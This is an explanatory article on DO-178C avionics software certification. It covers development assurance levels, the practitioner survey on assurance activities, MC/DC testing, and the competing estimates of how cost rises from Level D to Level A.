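# The cost and schedule burden of certified safety-critical software

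## What certification asks of safety-critical software

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people, such as the software that moves an airliner's control surfaces, sets railway signals or triggers a car's brakes. In aviation and many other fields, a company needs a regulator's permission before a product containing such software enters service. To get it, the company has to show that the software runs and how it was specified, written and checked. Assurance is the work of producing evidence that software does what it should, whether or not a regulator asks for it. Certification is a regulator's acceptance, based on such evidence, that a product meets its safety requirements. In aviation, the product is an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment, not a program on its own. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA reconstruction of the reasoning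 behind the main aviation software standard, notes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has long approved software only for specific products.

Regulators want evidence about the development process because testing alone cannot show that complex software is safe. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's current guidance on aircraft systems, allows exhaustive testing and direct inspection for simple systems. For complex ones, the FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine every state the system might enter, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. (A controller that reads four 16-bit sensor values has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years.) The applicant, the company seeking approval, may then rely on development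 assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that it has found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

Developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011 as the successor to editions of 1982, 1985 and 1992. The standard is not law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show compliance, and a company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) takes the same position, and asks that any alternative ensure an equivalent level of software safety and have the agency's approval. DO-178C consists mainly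 of objectives, and a company can largely choose how to meet them if the regulator agrees.

### From failure effect to integrity level

The amount of evidence a regulator requires depends on how bad a failure would be. Grades of required rigor are generally called integrity levels. In civil aviation, they are called development assurance levels, or DALs (some engineers say "design assurance levels"), and run from A, the most demanding, to E. The applicant's engineers determine the level through a hazard analysis, in which they list the aircraft's functions and classify the effects of each one failing or working incorrectly into one of five severity classes. For most classes, the FAA also limits how often the failure may occur.

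| Failure class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
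| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less (no calculation required) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

An airliner's flight control computer turns the pilots' movements of the controls into commands to the elevators. If it sends a wrong command close to the ground and the pilots cannot override it, the aircraft can no longer fly and land safely. The FAA expects applicants to classify such a condition as catastrophic unless other guidance applies. A catastrophic condition must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it.

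For the hardware, designers can largely meet both requirements by installing several computers. This does not work for the software, because three computers running the same program contain the same mistakes, and the FAA treats failures with a common cause as a single failure. Testing could not demonstrate the required failure rate either, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The software is therefore assigned a level instead of a measured failure rate, in this case Level A. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the flight control computer as a typical Level A case. The passenger entertainment system on the same aircraft should have no safety effect when it fails, which puts its software at Level E, though the developer still has to justify that classification to the regulator.

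DO-178C takes the software level as given, so engineers determine it in a separate analysis. According to Holloway and Graydon, assigning Level D to software that deserves Level A makes it more likely to fly with undetected critical errors, while assigning Level A to software that deserves Level D wastes resources. The company that performs the analysis also pays to meet the resulting level.

Other industries grade their software in the same spirit but on scales of their own.

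| Scale | Field | Least to most demanding | What sets the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAL | Civil aviation (DO-178C for software) | E, D, C, B, A | Severity of the failure's effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it |
| SIL (safety integrity level) | Industrial plant (IEC 61508) and rail (EN 50716 for software) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | How far a safety function must reduce risk |
| ASIL (automotive safety integrity level) | Road vehicles (ISO 26262) | A, B, C, D | Severity of injury, how often the driving situation arises, and whether the driver could keep control |

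These scales are not equivalent, and their letters are easy to confuse because A is the strictest level for aircraft but the least strict for cars. The scales also use different inputs, so two car faults with equally deadly outcomes can get different ASILs if one occurs only in a rare driving situation. The treatment of techniques differs too. MC/DC, a strict test criterion, is an objective at DAL A, whereas the industrial and automotive standards only "highly recommend" it at SIL 4 and ASIL D. A cost figure from a SIL 3 rail project therefore cannot be used as the cost of a DAL B aircraft project, even if the two levels look similar on a chart.

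### What each level adds

The level determines which objectives a project must meet. Umer gives 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D. Level E has none. Some objectives also require independence, which means that someone other than the author must verify the work, although a tool can sometimes do this instead. The widely repeated counts of objectives requiring independence are 30, 18, 5 and 2 for Levels A to D, but IBM's *DO-178C compliance*, an undated white paper from a company that sells requirements management software, gives a higher number for each level.

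| DAL | Objectives | Needing independence (common count) | Needing independence (IBM) | Main additions over the level below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | 33 | MC/DC; checks on machine code that does not trace to source code |
| B | 69 | 18 | 21 | Decision coverage in testing; checks that requirements and design are verifiable and suit the target computer |
| C | 62 | 5 | 8 | Detailed low-level requirements, design and source code reviews, written standards, statement coverage |
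| D | 26 | 2 | 5 | (Starting point) Software requirements that satisfy the system's, tests against them, version control |

The two counts differ by three each time. Three objectives on dealing with the regulator apply at every level, and IBM may have included them, but it does not explain the difference in its paper. Both series add 13 independence requirements between C and B, which is also the total in Holloway and Graydon's breakdown.

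The number of objectives at each level is a poor guide to cost. Level A has only 3 percent more objectives than Level B, but one of the two extra objectives is MC/DC, which applies to every decision in the program. Level A also requires independence for twelve more objectives than Level B does. Most of those already exist at Level B, where the author may do the checking, so bringing in a second person changes the labor but not the number of objectives. The objectives also differ enormously in size. Labeling the items under version control counts as one objective, and so does showing that the machine code complies with the low-level requirements, even if there are thousands of those requirements.

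DO-178C depends on sound documents, but its objectives do not always require a company to show that every part of every document is complete and consistent. Holloway and Graydon suspect that some assessors ask for this and others do not, and that the difference may explain some of the variation in effort that companies report anecdotally.

### The evidence chain

To meet an objective, a company needs material on file that an outsider can inspect. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), an aid for the agency's engineers, lists 22 kinds of such material, from plans and source code to problem reports. The five plans come first, and cover certification, development, verification, version and change control, and quality assurance.

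Suppose an aircraft's designers decide that the flight control computer must keep the elevator within a limit that shrinks as airspeed rises. The software team receives this as a system requirement, restates it as a high-level requirement on the software, and then breaks that into low-level requirements precise enough to program from: read the airspeed, look up the limit, and reduce any command that exceeds it. Programmers write source code to match, and a compiler translates it into the executable object code that the aircraft carries. Testers derive test cases from the requirements, run them on the object code and record the results. Reviewers compare each product with the one it came from. At Level C and above, the team also identifies which parts of the code the tests never reached.

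Traceability means recording links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that implement and test it. The team uses these links to check that every requirement has code and a test, and that every piece of code has a requirement to justify it. Code without a requirement might do something nobody asked for, so the team must either remove it or add the missing requirement. Sometimes the designers need a low-level requirement for something the higher-level requirements don't cover. The team must report this "derived requirement" to the people responsible for the safety analysis, because it may introduce a hazard they haven't considered.

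The chain shows only that the software meets its requirements. Holloway and Graydon stress that the system requirements come from outside DO-178C. If the designers chose the wrong elevator limit, the software team could implement it faithfully and satisfy all 71 objectives.

A compiler can introduce errors, which is one reason testers check the object code as well as the source. If a team wants a tool to replace or automate a required activity, with nobody checking the output, it must qualify the tool by providing evidence that the tool can be trusted to do so. DO-178C has five tool qualification levels. According to the FAA's 2017 guidance, a tool whose output becomes part of a Level A program needs the strictest level, and qualifying it takes much the same effort as developing airborne software. A tool that only checks other work, and so could at worst miss an error, needs the fourth or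 fifth level.

The FAA reviews the chain in stages. It delegates much of this work to designated engineering representatives, industry specialists who act on its behalf and may be employees of the manufacturer, but it keeps the final approval. There are commonly four reviews: one of the plans, one when about half of the development material exists, one about halfway through verification, and one of the complete evidence. The company submits a small set of documents and must produce any of the rest on request.

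### Three kinds of cost, and the baseline

People may use "the cost of certification" to mean the cost of any of three things. The first is ordinary development, which is the specifying, designing, coding and testing that a competent team would do for any serious product. The second is the extra assurance work that the integrity level adds, such as second reviewers, coverage analysis, trace links and qualified tools. The third is dealing with the regulator, which involves meetings, submissions, questions and waiting.

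Liaison with the regulator, the last of these, is what the word "certification" brings to mind, but it accounts for little of the difference between levels on paper. Holloway and Graydon point out that its objectives are identical from Level D to Level A. The hours spent on them may still grow, for the same reasons that any count of objectives is a poor guide to effort. If the FAA chooses not to take part in the liaison process, the applicant may consider those objectives satisfied only after producing the specified data, and all the other objectives for the level still apply. A reform that shortened the wait for the regulator would leave most of the assurance work unchanged.

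Ordinary development is harder to separate from extra assurance, because the difference depends on what a company already does. A well-run software organization already writes plans, reviews its code, tracks its bugs and controls its versions, so much of the DO-178C list is its normal practice with stricter records. Nearly all of the list is new to a company that doesn't write down its requirements.

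A cost multiplier for Level A software is its cost divided by the cost of the same software built to a baseline, which is whatever ordinary process someone has chosen for comparison. The multiplier therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies would each spend $3 million on the same Level A program. The first would otherwise have written it quickly, with light testing and few documents, for $1 million, so it reports a multiplier of 3. The second has a careful normal process that would have cost $2 million, so it reports 1.5. The third compares Level A with its own Level C work, which would have cost $2.5 million, so it reports 1.2.

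The numerator needs the same care, since one company may include tool purchases and regulator meetings in the $3 million and another may not. Published figures often omit these details. For example, IBM puts the possible increase at 25 to 40 percent over projects that need not comply with DO-178C, but it does not specify the level or describe the process those other projects followed. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the other projects were done carelessly or were done carefully but not certified.

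## Which activities add the cost

Companies seldom publish how many hours each assurance activity takes. The most detailed public evidence is a survey of engineers' opinions that is now more than 25 years old. In the late 1990s, aviation companies complained to the FAA that software approval took too much time and money and that parts of it achieved little. The agency commissioned an independent team to find out whether it could cut the cost without making aircraft less safe. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey et al., 1999) reports the team's findings.

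Nobody kept a public list of people who worked on certified software, so the team could not draw a random sample. It approached companies that had come to its workshops, belonged to RTCA or appeared on FAA lists. A contact at each company then registered staff who had experience with DO-178B, the edition then in force. More than 70 US companies registered 416 people, of whom 300 replied and 292 gave usable answers. Three-quarters worked for suppliers of airborne equipment. Most had spent ten years or more in aviation software, but about 71 percent had completed five or fewer DO-178B projects.

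For each of several activities, the team asked whether the cost was negligible, small, substantial or nearly prohibitive, how valuable the requirement was, and how much of the work the company would still do if nobody required it.

### Requirements, traceability and review

Low-level requirements take time because they have to cover every case. For the elevator limit described earlier, engineers would have to state what the software does when the airspeed reading is missing or out of range, and when two sensors disagree. Many ordinary teams leave such choices to the programmer, but on a certified project each one becomes a written requirement that someone has to review, link to the other evidence and test.

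The survey had no section on the cost of writing requirements, but respondents' answers about errors suggest that this work matters. Of the respondents, 28 percent had worked on a DO-178B-compliant system in which a software-related error led to a service bulletin or an airworthiness directive, which are notices to operators that something needs fixing. They named 146 causes, of which 69 lay in the requirements, 32 in the design and 35 in the code. Derived requirements were a particular weakness. Only 9 percent of respondents handled them as the standard specifies, while 40 percent attached them to a loosely related higher-level requirement. Yet 22.6 percent said a derived requirement had led to a safety-related change in the system's design.

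Traceability is laborious because there are so many links. If a program has 5,000 low-level requirements, and each needs a link to its parent, one to the code and one to a test, the team maintains at least 15,000 links and has to recheck some of them after every change. In the survey, 55 percent called the cost substantial, but 87 percent thought the requirement valuable, and almost 66 percent said their company would do as much or almost as much without it. For those companies, most of the cost of traceability belongs in the baseline. Engineers use the links themselves, 91 percent in deciding what to retest after a change and 81 percent in working out what else a change affects.

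Independent review adds cost because a second person must spend time understanding the requirement or code well enough to find fault with it, recording the findings, and checking the author's corrections. About 47 percent of respondents able to judge called the cost of independence substantial, and 1 percent called it nearly prohibitive. Even so, 82 percent found the activity valuable, and 58.5 percent said their company would keep all or almost all of it. About one respondent in seven wrongly thought that DO-178B requires a separate organization rather than just a different person, so some companies may have been paying for more than they needed.

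### Structural coverage and MC/DC

Structural coverage analysis, the search for code that the tests never reached, gets stricter from Level C to Level A. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement. Level B also requires every decision, meaning every true-or-false expression, to come out both true and false during testing. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

A condition is a part of a decision that contains no "and", "or" or "not" of its own. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) sets out the four-part DO-178B definition of this coverage for practitioners. The tests must use every entry and exit point of the program, produce both outcomes of every decision, produce both values of every condition, and show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own. To show the last of these, engineers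 need a pair of tests for each condition, in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it.

Suppose software raises the ground spoilers, the wing panels that destroy lift after landing, if the pilot has armed them and the wheels are bearing weight or spinning. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough.

| A: armed | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers rise? | Test |
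|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Yes | |
| True | True | False | Yes | 1 |
| True | False | True | Yes | 2 |
| True | False | False | No | 3 |
| False | True | True | No | |
| False | True | False | No | 4 |
| False | False | True | No | |
| False | False | False | No | |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 2 and 3 only in C. Each pair produces one "yes" and one "no", so the tests show that each condition affects the outcome.

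Tests 1 and 4 alone would satisfy the Level B criterion, but they would miss a reversed wheel-speed check that made C true when the wheels stood still. MC/DC also requires tests 2 and 3, and the faulty code would fail both. MC/DC can still miss mistakes. If the programmer had misplaced the parentheses and written "(A and B) or C", the spoilers would rise whenever the wheels were spinning, even if the spoilers were not armed. All four tests would still pass and would give full MC/DC of the faulty code. Replacing test 4 with the combination false, false, true would expose the mistake.

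A decision with n different conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, because the first condition needs a pair and each further condition can share one test with an existing pair and add one more. *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage* (Chilenski, 2001), a Boeing engineer's study for the FAA, also examined a looser form, masking MC/DC, which lets other conditions change too if they cannot affect the outcome. In the spoiler example, B and C may swap values while A changes, because "B or C" stays true. The theoretical minimum for masking MC/DC is 2√n tests, rounded up.

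| Conditions in the decision | All combinations | Minimum for MC/DC | Minimum for masking MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 7 |
| 76 | About 7.6 × 10²² | 77 | 18 |

Decisions with many conditions are rare. Chilenski extracted 20,256 logical expressions from the code of five Level A systems. The largest had 76 conditions, but 81 percent had only one, in which case MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage does. If one counts the minimum for each expression separately, Chilenski's figures imply about 40,500 tests for decision coverage and 48,400 for MC/DC, an increase of about a fifth. (One run of the program exercises many decisions, so a real project would need fewer tests in both cases.)

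An increase of that size hardly explains why 67.5 percent of respondents with Level A experience called the cost of MC/DC substantial and another 7 percent called it nearly prohibitive. Much of the effort goes into finding inputs to the running program that give A, B and C the values in the table at that line, since testers can't simply set them directly. Each test should also follow from a requirement. When a gap remains, someone has to establish whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code can never run. Chilenski advises against writing tests from the code just to fill the gap, because such tests only show what the program does, not whether it does what it was supposed to do.

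Hayhurst and Veerhusen describe measuring coverage by hand for a whole project as labor-intensive, but tools can do it. Some of the remaining cost is avoidable. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) lists inadequate planning and inefficient testing strategies among the common problems. In the 1999 survey, 32.5 percent of respondents with Level A experience developed their coverage tests separately from their requirements-based tests, so they built two sets of tests where one set with some additions might have been enough.

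### Tools, documents and quality assurance

To qualify a tool that measures coverage, a team writes down what the tool should do, tests it against that description and keeps the records. About half of the respondents had qualified a tool. Of those, 36 percent called the cost substantial and 60 percent called it small or negligible. Through qualification, 44 percent had found an error in a development tool and 57 percent had found one in a verification tool. Yet over 63 percent said their company would do substantially less qualification, or none, if it were free to choose. One possible reason is that the errors were minor, but the survey did not establish how serious they were. Another is duplicated effort, since several respondents wanted exemptions for commercial tools with an established reputation.

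The cost of documentation is harder to isolate because nearly every activity produces some. Forty percent of respondents believed they produced some material solely for certification and never used it in development. But two-thirds did not consider DO-178B's documentation requirements excessive, and the others' complaints were often mistaken. When the team asked for examples of data the FAA had demanded without justification, more than half were things the agency was entitled to request, such as coding standards and the status of problem reports.

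Quality assurance staff check that the team follows its own plans and standards. Almost 32 percent of respondents called this cost substantial, and almost 73 percent said their company would keep all or nearly all of the work. Those from companies with many approvals a year reported lower costs, perhaps because those companies could spread the same staff and procedures over several projects.

### Costs caused by the regulator

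Liaison costs more when the regulator is inconsistent. The FAA handled software approvals through regional certification offices, which did not always agree. Of the 206 respondents who worked only on airborne systems, 77 knew their main office well enough to rate it, and 52 of those had dealt with more than one office. Thirty-nine had received conflicting guidance, interpretations or procedures from different offices in the previous three years, and 61 percent of them said this had caused major additional costs. The FAA also caused rework by going back on agreements. Half of the 77 reported that it had nullified a verbal agreement, and a fifth that it had nullified a written one. The most common explanation was a change of FAA staff.

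Fifty-five percent of respondents had been told, at or near the end of a project, to make document updates that they believed made no difference to the product's safety or maintenance. The updates delayed approval in 61 percent of these instances.

Reviewers on the manufacturer's side could also disagree. Fifty-eight respondents had worked on projects where several designated engineering representatives had overlapping duties, and 41 percent of those respondents blamed disagreements among the representatives for delays and wasted resources.

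This account comes only from the applicants; FAA staff were not asked the same questions. Many of the complaints about documents rested on a misunderstanding, so some of the "inconsistent" guidance may have been a correction. Still, a regulator could reduce this kind of cost without giving up any evidence about the software.

### The answers side by side

| Activity | Cost substantial | Extremely or somewhat valuable | Would keep all or almost all | Found errors through it |
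|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC/DC (Level A experience only) | 67.5% | 47.5% | 24% | 88%, mostly "rarely" |
| Traceability | 55% | 87% | 66% | Not reported |
| Independence | 47% | 82% | 58.5% | Not reported |
| Tool qualification (experienced users only) | 36% | Not reported | Under 37% | 44% (development tools), 57% (verification tools) |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 57 to 79%, depending on the objective | 73% | Not reported |

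A larger share of people call MC/DC costly than any other activity in this table, and only about a quarter would keep it up voluntarily. Many also consider traceability and independence expensive, but most of those who pay for them want them.

The percentages are shares of respondents and can't be converted into money. One engineer may call 5 percent of a budget substantial and another 30 percent, so the gap between 67.5 percent for MC/DC and 55 percent for traceability doesn't show that MC/DC costs more. The MC/DC answers also come only from people with Level A experience. Companies could register as many staff as they liked, which may have given large companies more weight, and the respondents' employers stood to gain from lighter requirements. Opinions about an activity's value don't measure how many faults it removed. The survey had no section on ordinary requirements-based testing, which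 could well take more hours than anything in the table.

The survey's age matters most for MC/DC, because several respondents said their costs had already fallen once they began using tools. DO-178C retains the MC/DC requirement. No public survey of similar scope appears to have repeated the questions since.

### Is MC/DC worth its cost?

Measured studies are also scarce, because companies do not like to publish their test results. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, avoided this problem by using HETE-2, a scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. Its attitude control software, about 6,000 lines of C, kept the spacecraft pointing the right way. The researchers first tested the software against its specification, then measured coverage and wrote extra tests to achieve MC/DC. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took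 about 40 percent of all testing time, so the coverage work added about two-thirds to the time spent on functional testing, even with good tools.

The extra testing also found faults that the functional tests had missed. The software recorded whether the satellite's solar paddles had opened. Programmers had changed this record from one bit to four, one per paddle, but had left the old check in several places. As a result, the software used the wrong inertia figures once the paddles were open. The functional tests had not revealed the fault because the two sets of figures were so similar. Another extra test crashed the program by selecting an invalid magnetometer. Much of the code that the functional tests had not reached handled errors, such as failed sensors and impossible voltages, which rarely arise in a normal simulation.

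These results come from one small program that was not written for an aircraft, and they support structural coverage in general more than they support MC/DC. Dupuy and Leveson report one problem that only MC/DC could have revealed, and they concede that it would have done no damage. Decision coverage could have caught the paddle fault, though they attribute this to a chance detail of the expression. MC/DC also added little cost, because only 11 percent of the program's decisions had more than one condition. Most of the 40 percent would therefore have remained under the Level B criterion.

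The survey offers more support for critics of MC/DC. Among respondents with Level A experience, 12 percent had never found an error with MC/DC that other testing had missed, and 59 percent had found such errors only rarely. But of the 116 who had found at least one, 21 said that some of the errors were safety-related. When software can bring down an airliner, finding an error of that kind, even rarely, may justify a lot of routine work. One respondent said that the errors were rare but the hardest to find.

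Chilenski sees coverage mainly as a check on the development process, so he thinks that counting errors misses its purpose. A gap in coverage shows that the requirements or the tests left out something the programmers thought necessary. He also estimated how likely a set of tests is to reveal that a programmer has implemented the wrong logical function. For three conditions, his formula gives about 50 percent for the single test that statement coverage needs, 75 percent for the two tests of decision coverage and 94 percent for the four tests of MC/DC. However, the formula depends only on the number of tests, and Chilenski acknowledges that any four different tests would score the same. It therefore supports running more tests but does not show whether the MC/DC rules pick better ones.

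There is very little evidence from finished software to settle the matter. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public data on the defect rate of Level A software or on the effectiveness of any single objective. Daniels cites a 2003 article by Andy German, who used the results of static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it) to compare software for the C-130J military transport and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B. This casts some doubt on the value of MC/DC, one of the main differences between the two levels, but it is far from decisive, since many anomalies are harmless and static analysis may not detect the faults that MC/DC is good at exposing.

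Daniels does not conclude that regulators should drop MC/DC. He notes that no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because of a software failure, and worries that a regulator who doesn't know why the standard works might remove the part that matters. The people revising the standard saw a similar gap. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), an overview of the changes, lists documenting the rationale for each objective among their tasks. Rushby, in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), discusses a more flexible approach, the safety case, which is a written argument that a particular system is safe. It could cost less by leaving out unnecessary work, but its quality depends on the people who write and check it. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

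Daniels proposes an experiment in which teams would verify existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to Levels D, C, B and A. They would record the hours spent and the defects found at each level.

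## How cost rises with the integrity level

*Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, calls the cost of complying with DO-178B "generally high". The cost is harder to quantify because, without an experiment like the one Daniels proposes, the only evidence is estimates by suppliers and consultants and records from a few finished projects. Level A software costs about 50 percent more than Level D according to one consultant's figures, and five to eight times as much according to an avionics maker's. Ganssle, in *Toyota's Expensive Software* (2014), says the cost of Level A code is unclear because the data are "sparse and proprietary".

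### Lines of code per day

The steepest estimate comes from Rockwell Collins, a US avionics maker. Its 2009 study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, examined the cost of certifying future aircraft radios. Philip Koopman, an embedded software researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reproduces the study's productivity figures in *Cost of highly safety critical software* (2018), as source lines of code (SLOC) completed per working day at each level. The right-hand column applies these figures to a program of 50,000 lines.

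| DAL | SLOC per person-day | Person-days for 50,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| D | 25 to 64 | 780 to 2,000 |
| C | 15 to 40 | 1,250 to 3,330 |
| B | 8 to 20 | 2,500 to 6,250 |
| A | 3 to 12 | 4,170 to 16,670 |

Such rates normally divide the finished lines of code by all the hours spent on a project, including requirements, reviews and tests, so they are much lower than typing speed.

Level A takes 5.3 times as long as Level D when the fastest rates for each are compared, and 8.3 times as long when the slowest are. Because the ranges are wide, a Level A project could need anywhere from about twice the effort of a Level D project, if the Level A project is fast and the Level D project slow, to 21 times the effort in the opposite case.

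The same Rockwell Collins report also includes models in which cost rises less steeply. *What is the Development Effort?*, an undated comparison by the Swiss engineering company Solcept, summarizes them. Their baseline is a company at level 2 or 3 of CMMI, a five-level scale of how disciplined a development process is. At level 2 a company plans and controls each project, and at level 3 all its projects follow a common, written process. By Solcept's reading, Level D software costs 2.0 to 2.9 times as much as software from such a company. Moving from Level D to Level C adds 54 percent, and moving from Level C to Level B adds another 43 percent, which makes Level B 2.2 times as expensive as Level D. The productivity table implies a factor of about 3.1 between Levels D and B.

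So a single report supports two quite different answers, and neither is based on identified projects. Rockwell Collins attributes its figures to sources such as "industry experience" and "industry averages", and Solcept could not find out where they came from.

### A much flatter estimate

Vance Hilderman, a consultant, estimates much smaller increases. Hilderman's baseline in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* is good financial or consumer software from a company between CMMI levels 2 and 3. Level D costs 15 percent more than this baseline, and Level C takes 35 percent more effort than Level D. Solcept puts Hilderman's next step, from C to B, at 10 percent, and Hilderman calls the difference between B and A "quite minor". Multiplied together, these increases make Level C about 1.55 times as expensive as the baseline and Level B about 1.7 times. If the 50,000-line program took 2,000 person-days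 at Level D, it would take about 3,000 at Level B and slightly more at Level A, far fewer than 16,670.

Hilderman argues that moving from Level C to Level B adds little cost because the expensive work is already done. Level C tests of low-level requirements normally exercise 80 to 90 percent of the branches in the code, so only the rest need extra tests at Level B. Good companies also have independent reviews and tight version control before they attempt Level B.

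The argument about Level A is weaker. Hilderman points out that a Level A system must be a hundred times more reliable than a Level B system, and that the improvement has to come from redundant hardware. This explains why nobody expects the software itself to be a hundred times better, but it doesn't show that MC/DC and independent checks on twelve more objectives add few hours of work.

Hilderman's Level D also exceeds the standard, because it generally includes low-level requirements, which DO-178C mandates in detail only at Level C and above. A company that already does some of the Level C work at Level D will find the step between them small.

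The data have problems too. The figures in Hilderman's trade-press article *DO-178 and DO-254 compliance for unmanned aircraft avionics needn't be expensive* (2018) come from dozens of "gap analyses", which each take two to four weeks and compare a company's existing process with the standard. A gap analysis can identify the work a company still has to do, but it doesn't measure what that work eventually costs. Hilderman also has a commercial reason to present certification as affordable with the right help, as chief executive of AFuzion, which sells training and consulting to companies seeking certification.

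Hilderman also says that, overall, DO-178C raises initial engineering costs by 25 to 40 percent, which is less than the 55 percent that the individual steps imply for Level C. The range predates DO-178C. Rockwell Collins quoted it in 2009 for DO-178B and argued that it was far too low. IBM gives the same range, which may well come from the same estimate.

### How much the baseline explains

Solcept's rule of thumb assigns a factor of 1 to "normal" product development, which follows no particular process, and 3 to structured development, which has written requirements, reviews and version control. Levels D and C get 5, and Levels B and A get 7. Solcept then converts other people's multipliers to the same baseline to try to make the competing estimates comparable.

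The comparison includes multipliers for road vehicles from an article on the 2018 edition of ISO 26262: 1.5 to 3 for ASIL A, 2 to 4 for ASIL B, 5 to 8 for ASIL C and 10 or more for ASIL D. The baseline is a "functional system", which Solcept suspects already follows some process standard. The article presents the numbers only as an example of what "could be considered".

| Estimate for the most demanding levels | Baseline used | Multiplier on that baseline | Multiplier on "normal" development |
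|---|---|---|---|
| Hilderman, DO-178C paper (DAL B) | CMMI 2 to 3 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Hilderman, separate quick method (DAL B, ASIL D) | Basic development | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Solcept's rule of thumb (DAL B and A) | "Normal" development | 7 | 7 |
| Rockwell Collins, milder model (DAL B) | CMMI 2 to 3 | 4.4 to 6.4 | 11 to 16 |
| ISO 26262 article (ASIL C and D) | "Functional system" | 5 to 10 or more | 10 to 20 or more |

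(Solcept prints 5 as the lower end of the last range, but its own formula gives 10.)

The estimated cost increase depends heavily on the baseline. Hilderman's two estimates, 1.7 and 5.7, differ mainly because the second starts from a company with hardly any process. Measured from that baseline, the first becomes 5.1. In Solcept's scheme, a company without structured development triples its costs by adopting it, before attempting any integrity level. Going from there to Levels B and A multiplies the cost by only another 2.3.

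Aviation companies are rarely at the lowest CMMI level. In the 1999 survey by Hayhurst and colleagues, just over half of the respondents knew their company's rating on CMMI's forerunner, and more than 90 percent of those put it at level 2 or higher. Hilderman's baseline therefore suits an established avionics supplier, while the figures in the right-hand column may be closer for a startup.

Ganssle reports that a study by Oddur Benediktsson found the same for IEC 61508. Companies with highly disciplined processes paid nothing extra for the best possible software, while companies with an ad hoc approach paid 70 percent more. These figures exclude the certification effort itself.

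But different baselines can't explain the whole disagreement. Hilderman and Rockwell Collins's milder model both start from CMMI level 2 or 3, yet their cost multipliers for Level B differ by a factor of about 2.6 to 3.8. Comparing Level A directly with Level D requires no outside baseline, and the estimates of that cost ratio are still about 1.5 and 5 to 8.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the difficulty of the software rather than its integrity level. The rates in the productivity table come from different programs at different levels, not from the same program built to each level. Level A software includes flight controls, which have to react within milliseconds and handle many kinds of failure, while Level D software tends to do simpler things. Flight control software would take longer to write than a maintenance display even if neither needed certification.

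In *Only 10 lines of code per day*, Koopman (2010) considers less than one line an hour unusual for embedded software that isn't safety-critical, and up to three lines an hour reasonable for a fast team that writes little documentation. That is 8 to 24 lines in an eight-hour day, well below the 25 to 64 lines that Rockwell Collins gives for certified Level D work. Certification can hardly make engineers faster, so either the Level D programs are easier or the two sources count lines and hours differently. By these figures, Level A work, at 3 to 12 lines a day, would take only 2.0 to 2.7 times as long per line as Koopman's non-safety-critical software. In *Cost of highly safety critical software*, Koopman adds that experienced teams can write solid mission-critical software at up to 16 lines a day, roughly the Level B rate.

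Some cost multipliers are large because their baseline is small. Aviation Week's *While It Might Take Only One Man-Year* reports an executive's estimate that Level A code taking one person-year to write could need another 6 to 10 person-years to complete certification. The total is 7 to 11 times the baseline, but that baseline counts only coding, and any serious project includes other work.

The numerator can vary just as much. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that Rockwell Collins found its certification costs had exceeded its product development costs for the first time. The causes were increasingly connected cockpits and the hurdles to approval in several countries. A software team's hours would not fully capture either.

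### The COCOMO II equation

Software cost models start from the size of a program and adjust for its circumstances. COCOMO II, which Barry Boehm and colleagues published in 2000, uses this equation:

Effort = 2.94 × Size^E × (product of the effort multipliers)

Effort is in person-months of 152 hours, and size is in thousands of source lines. Each effort multiplier represents one circumstance, such as the skill of the programmers, and equals 1 when that circumstance is typical. The exponent depends on five "scale factors":

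E = 0.91 + 0.01 × (sum of the scale factors)

The scale factors reflect how familiar the project is, how rigid its requirements and process are, how well the team has dealt with its risks, how well people work together, and how mature the company's process is. If E is greater than 1, effort grows faster than size.

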